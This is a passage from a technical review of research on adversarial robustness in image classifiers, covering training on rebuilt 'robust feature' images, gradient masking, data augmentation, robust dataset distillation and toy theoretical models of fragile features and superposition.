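| ResNet20 | Adversarial | 73.95 | 39.17 | 35.35 |

The 67.03% looks suspicious even without the last column. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.3% at this budget, and a four-layer network with standard training is unlikely to come that close. PGD also lowered the small network's accuracy by only five points, compared with about 27 for the adversarially trained version.

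ResNet20 was unusual in that it didn't resist even PGD after training on the adv-KIP images. Tsilivis and colleagues can't explain this, but they suspect that the network learns different features from those that suit a fully connected kernel.

When AutoAttack's four parts were run separately, the models appeared robust to only one of them. The small network trained on adv-KIP images scored 66.33% against the version of PGD that follows the cross-entropy loss. It scored 0.00% against the version that uses gaps between class scores, 0.00% against FAB, and 0.03% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Training on the robust-features dataset gave the same pattern, with 52.18% in the first test and almost zero in the others. So nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget, but the usual attack failed to find many of them.

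### How the gradients disappeared

Extreme confidence is one way a network can leave PGD without a gradient to follow. To check for this, Tsilivis and colleagues split the test images into those the small network classified correctly and those it didn't, and tracked both groups through training.

On correctly classified images, the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels both shrank towards zero. On misclassified images both kept growing, and the loss climbed into the hundreds. A loss of 100 means the network gave the correct class a probability of less than one in $10^{43}$. The networks were almost completely confident on nearly every test image, including those they got wrong. With adversarial training, however, the loss fell on both groups, and the finished network was, if anything, less confident than its accuracy justified.

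A likely cause is that once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can lower its loss further just by scaling up its scores. This raises its confidence in every answer, right or wrong, without changing any of them. The timing on the adv-KIP images fits this explanation. Clean accuracy rose quickly, but accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero.

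The optimisation in adv-KIP also favours flatter gradients. The attack used inside the loop follows gradients, so a training set that flattens the model's gradients satisfies the objective just as well as one that makes the model robust. Tsilivis and colleagues measured the kernel model's average gradient during the optimisation and found that it shrank.

This can't explain the failure of the robust-features dataset, since Ilyas and colleagues' procedure matches representations and doesn't involve an attacker. The training settings may matter more there. The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 networks for up to 2,000 passes over the data without augmentation. They chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD, which favours networks that mask their gradients. An earlier stopping point might have scored worse under PGD and better under AutoAttack, but the paper doesn't report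 one.

An early workshop version of the paper suggested penalising small gradients, varying the attack inside the loop, or mixing clean and robust losses. The full version reports results for the last two. When the attacker's cross-entropy loss was replaced with one that ignores the scale of the scores, the small network's accuracy was 64.88% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. When the outer loss was changed to TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, accuracy was 58.03% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. VGG11 did slightly better under AutoAttack, with 2.11% after the first change and 3.58% after the second, but these are averages over runs that varied a lot.

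Before this, researchers had mostly seen obfuscated gradients in defences that added unusual components to the network. Here the networks were ordinary and only the training had changed. Anyone who retrains a classifier on chosen images and tests it only with PGD could overestimate its robustness in the same way.

### The dispute over data augmentation

Li and colleagues objected that the re-test used no data augmentation. Training on CIFAR-10 normally shifts each image by a few pixels and mirrors it half the time, so a network rarely receives the same pixels twice. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images rebuilt with an L2-robust network and varied only the augmentation. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

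| Augmentation | No attack | L2 0.5 | L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82 | 8.24 | 4.27 |
| Flips | 79.77 | 14.23 | 8.45 |
| Crops | 80.27 | 18.83 | 12.47 |
| Flips and crops | 81.79 | 19.49 | 12.37 |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51 | 20.76 | 12.76 |

Flips and crops more than doubled robust accuracy while adding only four points of clean accuracy, and crops alone gave almost the whole gain. The gain in robustness is unlikely to be another effect of hidden gradients, because AutoAttack includes attacks that still work when a network is overconfident. A network trained on ordinary images with augmentation scored 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255, so augmentation isn't enough by itself.

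PGD also overestimated robustness by much less in this setting. At 4/255, the network kept 14.35% accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack and 12.37% under AutoAttack. A gap of two points is normal even for adversarially trained networks, whereas the small network's accuracy in the earlier study fell from 52.91% to zero.

Li and colleagues leave the explanation to further work. A network trained on the same 50,000 pictures at every pass may fit them using exact pixel patterns, which shifting the pictures would make less reliable. Shorter training (50 passes instead of up to 2,000) may also have helped, as may weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes a network less likely to scale up its scores.

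The main results of the two studies are not directly comparable. Tsilivis and colleagues report zeros at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the largest that Li and colleagues used. An L2 budget of 0.5 is easier still to withstand. The networks also differ in size. A ResNet-18 is far larger than the four-layer network and, despite the similar name, far larger than a ResNet20.

The smaller budgets that Tsilivis and colleagues tested on the images published by Ilyas and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Those images also came from an L2-robust network. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.47% for the small network, 0.19% for ResNet20 and 6.94% for VGG11. At L-infinity 4/255, it was 0.09%, 0.05% and 4.65%. The VGG11 results are close to the 8.24% and 4.27% that the ResNet-18 reached without augmentation. The missing augmentation therefore explains much of the collapse,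 but the choice of network also matters, since the other two had almost no robustness under the same conditions.

When the L2 budget is halved to 0.25, the models show some robustness even without augmentation. VGG11 scored 26.33% under AutoAttack, and the small network scored 10.42%. In the original experiment, a standard ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 4.49% at this budget under PGD, a weaker attack.

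Neither study reports a test of augmentation at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The closest result is from Crawford and colleagues, who report 2.0% accuracy under a targeted PGD attack at that budget. AutoAttack would probably not give a higher figure, so augmentation is unlikely to make models trained on the robust-features dataset robust at the budget most researchers use.

### Encoders trained without labels

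Li and colleagues also tested whether robust features stay robust when a network learns them in some other way. They trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images without labels. One used contrastive learning, one learned to fill in hidden patches, and one learned to remove added noise. They then used standard training to fit a linear classifier to each encoder's output, and ran AutoAttack at 4/255.

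The encoders gained almost no robustness. The lowest score was 0.23%, from the contrastive encoder, for images rebuilt with a robust network trained on labels, and 1.16% for images rebuilt with a robust contrastive network. The encoders that fill in patches or remove noise did slightly better than the contrastive one, but they also did so on ordinary photographs. Using augmentation while fitting the linear classifiers didn't help.

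These figures are probably weaker evidence against the rebuilt images than they seem. In the same comparison, a network trained with labels scored only 3.52% on the first set and 2.21% on the second, so there was little robustness to carry over. Both sets came from L-infinity-robust networks, unlike the set that produced the 12.37% result.

There is also reason to expect the method to fail without labels. Ilyas and colleagues' procedure starts from random pictures, which discourages a network from using leftover fragile patterns only if its training rewards predicting the label. A contrastive encoder has to tell pictures apart, and patterns left over from a particular truck or frog help it do that.

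Li and colleagues conclude that the data is not the only source of adversarial vulnerability, and that real robustness may need changes to both the data and the training. The conclusion may well be correct, but these tests don't establish it. The tests would establish it if the rebuilt images contained only robust features, but Crawford and colleagues' attack measurements make that doubtful.

The results with augmentation and with different networks are better evidence that a training set alone doesn't determine how robust a network will be. VGG11 and ResNet20, both trained on the same published images without augmentation, scored 6.94% and 0.19% at the same L2 budget.

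### Distilled training sets

More recent attempts to build robustness into training images come mostly from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. The usual aim is to save computation, and *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes adversarial robustness as relatively underexplored. But several groups have built small sets meant to make a network robust under standard training.

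Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, first tried distilling images from an adversarially trained network. Even with an adversarial training budget of only 1/255, the results were poor. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on ten distilled images per class had 12.81% clean accuracy, little better than guessing.

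They then turned to the shape of the loss around each image. For a quadratic approximation to the loss, written $\tilde\ell$, an attack of size $\rho$ can raise it only so far:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\tilde\ell(x+v)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert+\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lambda_1(x)$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest curvature of the loss at the image. The method, called GUARD, penalises this curvature during distillation. Xue and colleagues drop the gradient term by assuming that the loss is convex and that its gradient is small for a well-distilled set. The loss of a neural network isn't generally convex. Low curvature at an image can also come from overconfidence, because the loss is almost flat when it is near zero.

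The AutoAttack results suggest that GUARD does more than hide gradients. With ten images per class, the ResNet-18 had 57.93% clean accuracy, 23.87% under PGD and 19.69% under AutoAttack. Images distilled without the penalty gave 42.42%, 4.76% and 4.99%. The improvement is encouraging because GUARD needs no adversarially trained network. However, a later paper on distillation criticises the study for testing only relatively weak attacks. The network also scored 58.67% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is higher than its clean accuracy and impossible if the attack works properly.

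That criticism comes from Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*. They adversarially trained a network on the full dataset, saved its parameters after every pass, and optimised synthetic images so that standard training on them would move a new network along the same path:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{\lVert\theta^{S}_{t+N}-\theta^{D}_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^{D}_{t+M}-\theta^{D}_{t}\rVert^2}$$

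The new network starts from the saved parameters $\theta^D_t$ and takes $N$ steps on the synthetic images to reach $\theta^S_{t+N}$. The loss is the distance from there to the adversarially trained network's parameters $M$ passes later, divided by the distance that network travelled in those $M$ passes.

Directly copying the path that parameters take during adversarial training failed. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 4.80%, compared with 5.55% when the path came from standard training. Lai and colleagues found that parameters change more abruptly in adversarial training, which makes the path hard to match. Replacing each saved set of parameters with a running average raised accuracy to 11.85%.

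They ran AutoAttack only on the smallest set, which has one image per class. Accuracy fell from 35.96% without an attack to 12.21% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This is a very modest result, since a classifier that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class scores 10% under any attack. The test may also have been faulty, because the comparison method scored higher under AutoAttack (8.21%) than under a ten-step PGD attack (6.48%).

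The next attempt, *ROME*, trains the synthetic images so that a network represents clean and attacked pictures of the same class similarly. In *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) report improvements of nearly 40% under attacks with access to the network, measured on their own robustness index rather than in accuracy.

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed AutoAttack results. Its method, C2R, estimates how close an attack brings each image to being misclassified and works on the closest cases first. It also pulls attacked images towards others of the same class and away from those of different classes. The paper compares C2R with ROME and with D4M, which generates its images with a diffusion model. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a small convolutional network, with L-infinity budgets for AutoAttack.

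| Training images | Per class | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4M | 1 | 23.39 | 14.75 | 7.88 | 1.93 |
| ROME | 1 | 33.25 | 22.22 | 19.37 | 12.24 |
| C2R | 1 | 35.04 | 24.10 | 21.20 | 13.36 |
| D4M | 50 | 69.81 | 43.00 | 21.77 | 3.50 |
| ROME | 50 | 60.21 | 38.73 | 18.99 | 3.10 |
| C2R | 50 | 64.73 | 40.67 | 22.49 | 3.56 |

With one image per class, the two robust methods clearly beat D4M, but their clean accuracy is so low that the networks would be of little use. With 50 images per class, the advantage almost disappears. D4M beats both robust methods at 1/255, while C2R leads D4M by less than a percentage point at 2/255 and is about level with it at 4/255. At 8/255, C2R's accuracy is 2.58% even under PGD.

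For ROME and C2R, increasing the set from one image per class to 50 raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness at 4/255. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute a similar drop in their main results to synthetic images of different classes crowding together near the decision boundary. Larger sets may also have more room for fragile patterns. Either way, the robustness of models trained on very small sets is unlikely to persist when the sets grow large enough to train an accurate classifier.

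### What remains of the original claim

Ilyas and colleagues claimed that standard training on rebuilt images gives a network non-trivial robustness, and they tested this at L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.5, their ResNet-50 scored 21.85% under PGD, while the ResNet-18 with flips and crops scored 19.49% under AutoAttack. The networks and rebuilt images differ, but the scores are close enough to suggest that PGD did not greatly inflate the original result. Tsilivis and colleagues overstate their findings when they describe them as shattering a long-standing claim. Their further claim that these models fail once the perturbation is large enough is better supported.

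The claim about where vulnerability comes from needs a qualification. Changing the images can make a network with standard training more robust, but the effect depends heavily on the network and the training settings. With unfavourable ones, it can vanish even against L2 attacks of size 0.5.

Training on rebuilt images looks like a weak defense. The resulting models still misclassify roughly four in five test images under attack at L2 0.5, compared with about 29% under PGD for adversarial training in the original experiment. At 8/255, networks trained on the robust-features dataset or on adv-KIP images have practically no robustness, while adversarial training gave even the four-layer network 26% accuracy under attack.

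## Theory and toy models of retraining

The experiments on rebuilt images don't show why training on these images gives such limited robustness, because nobody can change one feature of a real network without changing the others. Researchers can easily change a single feature on its own in a small mathematical model.

### A classifier with two features

The following made-up example is small enough to check by hand. Each image has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The strong feature equals the label in 90% of images and its opposite in the other 10%. The fragile feature is always 0.1 times the label. An attacker may move each feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to flip the sign of the fragile feature but not the strong one. The classifier multiplies the features by weights $w_s$ and $w_f$, adds the results and takes the sign.

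The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training images. It has the shortest weight vector that satisfies

$$w_s+0.1\,w_f\ge 1,\qquad -w_s+0.1\,w_f\ge 1$$

The first condition comes from images in which the strong feature is right, and the second from images in which it is wrong. Adding them gives $w_f\ge 10$, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both has $w_f=10$ and $w_s=0$. This classifier ignores the strong feature. It gets every untouched image right and every attacked image wrong.

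Adding a million images in which the strong feature is right does not change the solution, because they only repeat the first condition. Training from scratch on those images alone removes the second condition. The best weights are then proportional to (1, 0.1), so the strong feature decides every case. Clean accuracy is 90%. Under attack, an image whose strong feature is right still scores 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, so robust accuracy is also 90%.

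Another option is to keep all the images but give the fragile feature a random sign in a share $q$ of them. No straight line separates the classes any more, so the maximum-margin rule doesn't apply. Logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier, still has a solution:

$$w_s=\ln 9\approx 2.20,\qquad 0.1\,w_f=\ln\frac{1-q/2}{q/2}$$

On ordinary test images, the fragile feature outweighs a wrong strong feature as long as $0.1\,w_f$ is above 2.20, which holds until $q$ reaches 20%. An attack shrinks the strong feature to 0.8 and reverses the fragile one, so the classifier withstands it once $0.1\,w_f$ drops below 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76, when $q$ passes about 29%.

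| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary, plus any number with the strong feature right | 100% | 0% |
| Only those with the strong feature right | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary, fragile sign random in 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary, fragile sign random in 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Ordinary, fragile sign random in 35% | 90% | 90% |

At 25%, the classifier has already lost clean accuracy without any gain. Retraining works here only if it makes the fragile feature less useful for fitting the training set, either by scrambling that feature or by removing the images that can be fitted only with that feature. Showing the strong feature more often does neither. Adversarial training reaches the same 90% and 90% without changing the image collection, because the attacker changes the fragile feature's contribution from $+0.1\,w_f$ to $-0.1\,w_f$, so its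 best weight is zero.

The maximum-margin solution describes where training ends up, but gradient descent takes a while to get there. Starting from zero weights with a step size of 1, logistic regression on the ordinary images first learns the strong feature and is 90% robust for about 800 steps. By about step 1,000, it has reached 100% clean accuracy and lost all its robustness. Adding images until the strong feature is right in 99% of them delays this loss to nearly step 13,000. Someone who stopped training before then might wrongly conclude that the extra images had prevented it.

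Training is also slow when it starts from a finished classifier. Suppose the classifier uses only the fragile feature and gives every image a score of 10, which means a confidence of about 99.995%. Further training only on images whose strong feature is correct eventually makes it robust, but this takes nearly eight billion steps because the loss is already almost zero and the gradient is tiny.

### Two Gaussian clouds

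Ilyas and colleagues give a more general version of this trade in their theoretical model. The images of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the two clouds centred on $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and sharing the covariance $\Sigma_*$. Training estimates the centre $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse covariance gives a large weight to directions in which the images vary little. Such a direction predicts the label very well even if the two centres are close together along it, and a small push along it is enough to change the predicted class. Non-robust features in this model are the directions in which the distance defined by the data's covariance disagrees with the attacker's L2 norm. For a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the images in each class vary equally in every direction.

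Training against an L2 attacker leaves the estimated centre alone but changes the covariance to

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. Take $1/\lambda=0.1$. A direction with variance 1 gets an estimated variance of 1.19, so its weight falls by about a sixth. A direction with variance 0.01 gets 0.137, and its weight falls to about a fourteenth of what it was. Adversarial training acts as if the fragile directions were much noisier than they are.

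That suggests a remedy: change only the data. Adding random noise of variance $v$ to every training point turns the covariance into $\Sigma_*+vI$, which also widens the narrow directions most. In this model at least, training on altered images with the standard objective can achieve much of what the adversarial objective does.

Relying less on the narrow directions lowers accuracy, because those directions were informative. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this tradeoff isn't inevitable. They describe a closely related distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but any standard loss finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust. They proved the covariance formula only for budgets below some threshold and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, and their whole analysis uses a linear classifier.

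### How many extra images a margin needs

Random noise looks much less promising when the training set has to be finite. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) examines how many altered copies it takes before every classifier that fits the data has a boundary some distance from the original points. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, it takes at least $d+1$ extra points. That many can also be enough to force the largest possible margin, but the construction places them using the best boundary, which training is supposed to find. If the extra points have to be small alterations of training points, some datasets need at least as many extra points as originals.

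For random noise of a fixed length $r$, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{total}}+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of noisy copies. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions. With 1,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 12% of the noise length. To raise it to half the noise length would take about $10^{165}$ copies. A random direction in a space that large hardly ever points towards the boundary, while an attacker's direction always does.

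Longer noise helps up to a point. If the noise is longer than the best margin by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, the noisy copies of the two classes mix and no linear classifier can separate them. Rajput and colleagues prove that when the noise is slightly shorter than this, a total of about $nd^2$ noisy copies of $n$ training points is enough to guarantee a constant fraction of the best margin. Ignoring constants, that is about 470 billion copies for CIFAR-10. They also analyze nonlinear classifiers that give the same label to everything between nearby points of one class. For these classifiers, some datasets need more than $n(d+1)$ small alterations to guarantee any margin.

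These worst-case numbers are probably too pessimistic, because they cover every classifier that fits the data, including ones that gradient descent would never find. The theory also doesn't cover crops, flips and rotations, because they move an image a long way in L2 distance. But a large margin on the training points doesn't guarantee robustness. The two-feature classifier above has the largest margin possible, and the attacker still fools it every time.

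### Which feature the network learns first

A different group of results looks at the order in which a network learns things. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, divide each image into patches. One patch holds a genuine feature, such as a cow facing right or a cow facing left, and another holds strong random noise that occurs in that image only. A two-layer convolutional network can fit an image either by learning the feature or by memorising the noise. Leaving out factors common to both, the times needed are roughly

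$$t_{\text{feature}}\sim\frac{1}{\rho_k},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\sim\frac{n}{\sigma^{q}}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of images with feature $k$, $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $q\ge3$ describes the curve of the network's activation function. With 10,000 images and $\sigma^q=100$, for instance, the cutoff is a share of about 1%. The network memorises images with rarer features, and then it has no errors left to learn from.

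Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation, the network fits its training set perfectly but does little better than guessing on new images with the rare features. Augmentation that makes all the features equally common lets the network learn all of them. The proof requires patches with far more than $n^2$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, while a whole image has only 3,072 dimensions. The proof also covers training only until the network fits the data, so longer training might still pick up the rare features.

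They tested the idea on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs by adding a row of random pixel values as a spurious cue, in the upper half of some cat images and the lower half of some dog images. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels on each pass improved accuracy on test images without the row. This worked even when the cat rows and dog rows never overlapped, which meant the row's position still identified the class but was harder to learn.

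Another experiment by Shen and colleagues resembles the two-feature example with its million useless images. They trained a small convolutional network on synthetic data in which the feature could appear at any of 15 positions, then added extra examples with the feature at one position only. Accuracy stayed the same or fell unless the noise was very strong. However, all of these tests measure accuracy without an attacker, and a rare feature is not necessarily robust.

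Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, set up a similar race between robust and fragile features. Each image has a few patches with a robust feature of strength $\alpha$ and many patches with a fragile feature of strength $\beta$, where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$. A cat's ears take up a few patches, and faint fur texture takes up most of the rest. Early in training, the weight $A$ on the robust feature and the weight $B$ on the fragile one grow as

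$$\Delta A\propto A^{2}\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto B^{2}\sum_{\text{fragile patches}}\beta^3$$

Li and Li's simulation has one robust patch with $\alpha=2$ and 15 fragile patches with $\beta=1$. The sums of cubes are 8 and 15, so the network learns the fragile feature faster and has barely learned the robust one by the time it fits the data. They prove that standard training then gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

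Adversarial training starts in the same way. But as the fragile weight grows, so does the attack on it, and an attacker with a budget of 1.2 can erase a feature of strength 1. The fragile patches then stop contributing to learning. A robust patch of strength 2 retains a strength of at least 0.8, so it keeps contributing, and the robust weight eventually overtakes the fragile one. In the simulation, this took about 150 passes through the data, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

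Retraining on images that show robust features looks clearly better here than in the two-feature example. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 2.5 would increase the first sum from 8 to 15.6, against 15 for the second, which is just enough to put the robust feature ahead without an attacker. This follows from Li and Li's growth formula, but they don't test it, and their theorems assume a much bigger gap.

The two models give different results because the robust feature alone can fit all the training data in only one of them. In Li and Li's data, the robust feature is always right, so whichever feature the network learns first is enough to fit every image. In the two-feature example, the robust feature is wrong in 10% of images, so the network eventually learns the fragile feature to fit those. Clearer images should therefore help most when robust features can fit the whole training set. Ordinary photographs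 probably don't meet that condition, because they include awkward angles, partly hidden objects and wrong labels.

### Fragile parts inside useful features

So far, the robust and fragile features have been separate. In *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), each useful feature contains a fragile part, which is much harder to remove by choosing images. Each input combines a few "words" from a large dictionary, much as a picture contains a few of the many possible edges and textures. The label depends on a weighted sum of the words present.

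Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer network with standard training learns the words, with many neurons each responding mainly to one. Each neuron also picks up a tiny amount of nearly every other word, which they call a dense mixture, because at each step gradient descent adds whatever agrees with the label on average. The mixture does little harm on a clean image, since only a few words are present and their tiny contributions mostly cancel. But an attacker can slightly change the amount of every word at once so that the contributions add up. With 10,000 words, images of length about 1 and an attack of length 0.2, the attack changes the mixture's output roughly 20 times as much as a typical clean image does.

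Under the theorem, robust accuracy stays near zero even with unlimited training images, a penalty on large weights and extremely long training. The perturbation that causes this doesn't depend on the particular network, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Retraining on images picked to show the words clearly would probably not remove the vulnerability, because every word would still agree with the label on average, and that agreement produces the mixture.

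In this model, adversarial training that starts from a network produced by standard training removes the mixtures and changes little else, so the network keeps its existing features and learns no new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar pattern in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, whose robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42% although most of its weights kept roughly the same direction.

They also prove that no linear classifier can be robust on this data, even when a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Robustness here requires a network that can ignore small inputs, which is possible with a threshold but not with a weighted sum alone. Neither the two-feature example nor the Gaussian model can show this effect.

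### Features that share dimensions

Another account attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. If a layer with 20 dimensions stores 100 features, their directions have to overlap, by about 0.2 each when spread as evenly as possible. If an attacker can change every feature by 0.05, a feature with its own dimension moves by 0.05, but one that overlaps with the other 99 can move by 0.05 + 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1.04, because changes to the others also affect it. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the overlaps rarely matter.

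*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features it stored per dimension, but left open how much superposition matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further with the same kind of network, which compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions on data in which each feature was active anywhere from 10% of the time to always. When features were rarer, the network stored more of them and was generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs.

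Gorton and Lewis then ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced both vulnerability and superposition, and in the networks they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large. Some of the robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. In full-size networks, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly.

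The first of these experiments changed the data and kept the objective. When more features were active at once, standard training produced less superposition and a less vulnerable network. The test inputs changed along with the training inputs, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller. It is speculative, but if the result carried over to photographs, the most helpful images might be crowded ones with many features rather than clean pictures of a single robust feature.

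*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. Its toy network must pick the class with the most evidence, so the right answer can be recomputed after every attack. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD found attacks that closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps. When it had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

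The data also affected how the features overlapped. When the classes' features were active independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When a fixed pattern determined which features appeared together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and an attack on one fooled another 98% of the time. So the choice of training images can affect which attacks work, even if it doesn't remove them.

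The explanation accounts for less on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They also argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with, which would mean that no set of images is robust in itself.

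In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts. Elimadi again uses 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplies 30 by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the network with standard training dropped none at two of those levels. This suggests that adversarial training may reduce superposition simply because it leaves fewer features to store.

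The chosen numbers nearly guarantee this result. A fragile feature never exceeds 0.2, so leaving one out adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, while leaving out a robust one can add as much as 36. The attack's length is a tenth of the average input's. When each feature is active 10% of the time, that comes to nearly 1, about five times the largest value a fragile feature can take. Elimadi acknowledges that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. The four sparsity levels also come from a range chosen because adversarial training consistently drops more features there. The network reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting labels, so "fragile" here means low-amplitude, regardless of whether a feature is useful for classification.

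### From toy models to photographs

These models differ from a real classifier mainly in that their features are specified in advance. In the two-feature example, anyone can scramble the fragile feature without changing the strong one. Rebuilt photographs, however, seem to keep some fragile patterns along with the robust ones, plausibly because of the mixtures Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

The sharp thresholds are also unlikely to appear in real networks. In the two-feature example, scrambling 10% of the images has no effect on robustness, which appears all at once at 29%. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Horne found a large gain from the first 10% of rebuilt images and a steady rise after that. A network that uses thousands of features of different strengths should behave this way, because each feature would have its own threshold and the weakest would drop out first.

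Another gap is that the theorems on how networks learn features cover only two-layer networks, and Li and Li's attacker takes a single gradient step, which is much weaker than PGD. They also tracked deep networks during training on CIFAR-10 and the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, using rebuilt images to measure which kind of feature the networks had learned. Standard training mostly favoured fragile features and adversarial training strengthened robust ones, as the theory predicts. But the fragile test images came from a standard network and the robust ones from an adversarially trained network, so Li and Li partly assumed the distinction they were trying to check.

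## Photographs chosen or edited to change which cue a model uses

People can see some of the cues in a photograph, such as the water behind a duck, and change them one at a time. Researchers can paste the duck onto a meadow, train a network on the new picture and measure whether the network still relies on the water. They know what they changed, whereas nobody can be confident about what changed in images rebuilt from a robust network's representation. But these experiments deal with spurious cues such as backgrounds, not the faint patterns that attackers exploit, and most of them involve no attacker.

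### Finding the cues

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for such cues in 232 ImageNet classes without guessing in advance what they were. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because units in the last hidden layer of such a network often respond to things people recognise. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by the weight connecting it to that class. The five units with the largest products contributed most to the network's prediction of that class.

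For each unit, crowd workers then saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the pixels responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered copies help when a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

Five workers voted on whether each unit responded to part of the object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, including all five units for three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt). For each unit, Singla and Feizi then collected the 65 images from its class that activated it most and used the heat maps as rough masks. In a second survey, workers looked at the images with the strongest and weakest activations in each set, and agreed that they showed the same thing for 152 of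 the 160 spurious units.

With the masks, researchers can test any network by adding noise to one region at a time. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network's accuracy therefore depended largely on cues other than the bird.

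The search is far from complete. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so searching beyond the top five would probably find more. The method may also miss cues that have no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

### Adding noise around the object

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and trained networks with them. A mountain shows why they needed separate labels for each class: it is a spurious cue for the Alpine ibex but an essential part of a volcano. Their training images have the form

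$$x^*=x+z\odot(1-c),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

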